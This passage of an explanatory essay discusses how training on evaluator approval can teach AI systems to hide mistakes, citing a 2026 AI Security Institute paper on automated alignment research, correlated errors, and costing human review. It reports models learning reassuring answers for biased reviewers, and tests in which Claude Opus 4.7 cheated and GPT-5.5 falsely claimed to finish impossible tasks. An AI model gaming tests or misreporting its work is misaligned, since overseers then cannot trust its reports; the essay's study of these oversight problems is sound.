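Both proofs assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. The first result describes an ideal system that no real model matches, and it applies to almost all environments of a restricted kind, in which the system makes a single decision that affects only its reward. The second proves that training could go wrong but doesn't establish how often it would. A developer could avoid this problem by using a method that favours honest systems, perhaps by examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest research in this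 direction but don't offer a solution.

The evaluator is sincere, since she always rewards what she believes. An evaluator with a motive would make the problem worse, because motives produce predictable errors. If a reviewer who gets a bonus for a launch approves every result that might otherwise delay it, a capable model can learn to give reassuring results on those questions. The model would learn much less from a tired rater who clicks at random.

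Replacing the reviewer with an AI grader doesn't avoid these results, because the proofs don't assume the evaluator is human. It could make mistakes easier to learn, because a single grader has the same blind spots on every output it scores, whereas many human raters have different blind spots, some of which average out.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Developers also hope to use AI systems for AI safety research, with people reviewing the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Two of its authors, Buhl and Pfau, also led the debate safety case, which identified the risk that an AI-simulated judge could misrepresent human verdicts.

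One argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the intentions of another. If developers train AIs to do research by rewarding human approval, the training discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 pieces of work. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes each kind in the same proportion:

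| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle mistakes | 20 | 18 |
| Mistakes that reviewers catch | 74 | 9 |
| Mistakes that reviewers miss | 26 | 17 |

The work has improved, since even the number of missed mistakes has fallen by about a third. But the number reviewers catch has fallen by 88%, so they may greatly overestimate how much more reliable the system has become. They also now catch only about a third of its mistakes, down from three-quarters. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes no human researcher would, which reviewers won't think to look for, and that the volume of work may push people to review it too quickly.

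Correlated mistakes are even harder to account for. AI systems that do research may share weights, training data and reward models, so their results may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. A person combining the papers might not know that they share the assumption.

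Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect these problems but don't measure how AI-made errors compare with human ones. They acknowledge that human researchers also share biases. For decades, for example, physicists believed in the aether, a nonexistent medium for light waves. Science usually recovers from such errors because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a false assurance of safety might lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone could correct the error.

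For now, many AI errors are fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. The right answer in those tests was clearly to admit that the task couldn't be done, but there is no such test for spotting a weak argument about what an experiment implies.

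### Fewer and more important judgements

As AI systems take over routine grading, people make fewer decisions, but each matters more. They choose the principles, test the grader and decide what the evidence shows. Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers to eventually act rather like a funding body assessing the results of a grant.

Using AI for most comparisons could make good human judgement easier to obtain. A developer that pays $2 each for a million comparisons spends $2 million. If AI did the comparisons and left 1,000 decisions for people, the same budget would allow $2,000 per decision, ignoring the cost of the AI. That could pay two or three specialists to spend several hours on each question independently, which the developer couldn't afford for ordinary labels. The larger budget per decision could also let the developer choose the specialists at random from an outside pool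 and pay them from a separate fund, as in the Gujarat pollution audits.

The people who make decisions about AI evaluators may care more about the outcome than the human raters those evaluators replace. A contractor comparing two chatbot replies seldom cares which one wins, but a manager deciding whether an AI grader is reliable enough for a product launch may care a great deal, and so may the manager's colleagues. These decisions are also likely to be ones that nobody could reduce to simple facts. Bowkis and colleagues note that existing oversight schemes assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, while even experts disagree on questions like these.

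AI graders seem to be a good remedy for careless labelling but not for motivated judgement, unless the developer spends some of the savings on independent evaluators. Even then, a small number of decisions provides little evidence about the people who make them. A bias may show up in the record of a rater who compares thousands of replies, but a reviewer who makes ten major decisions a year would need 25 years to produce 250 verdicts, and someone would still have to know which of them were wrong.
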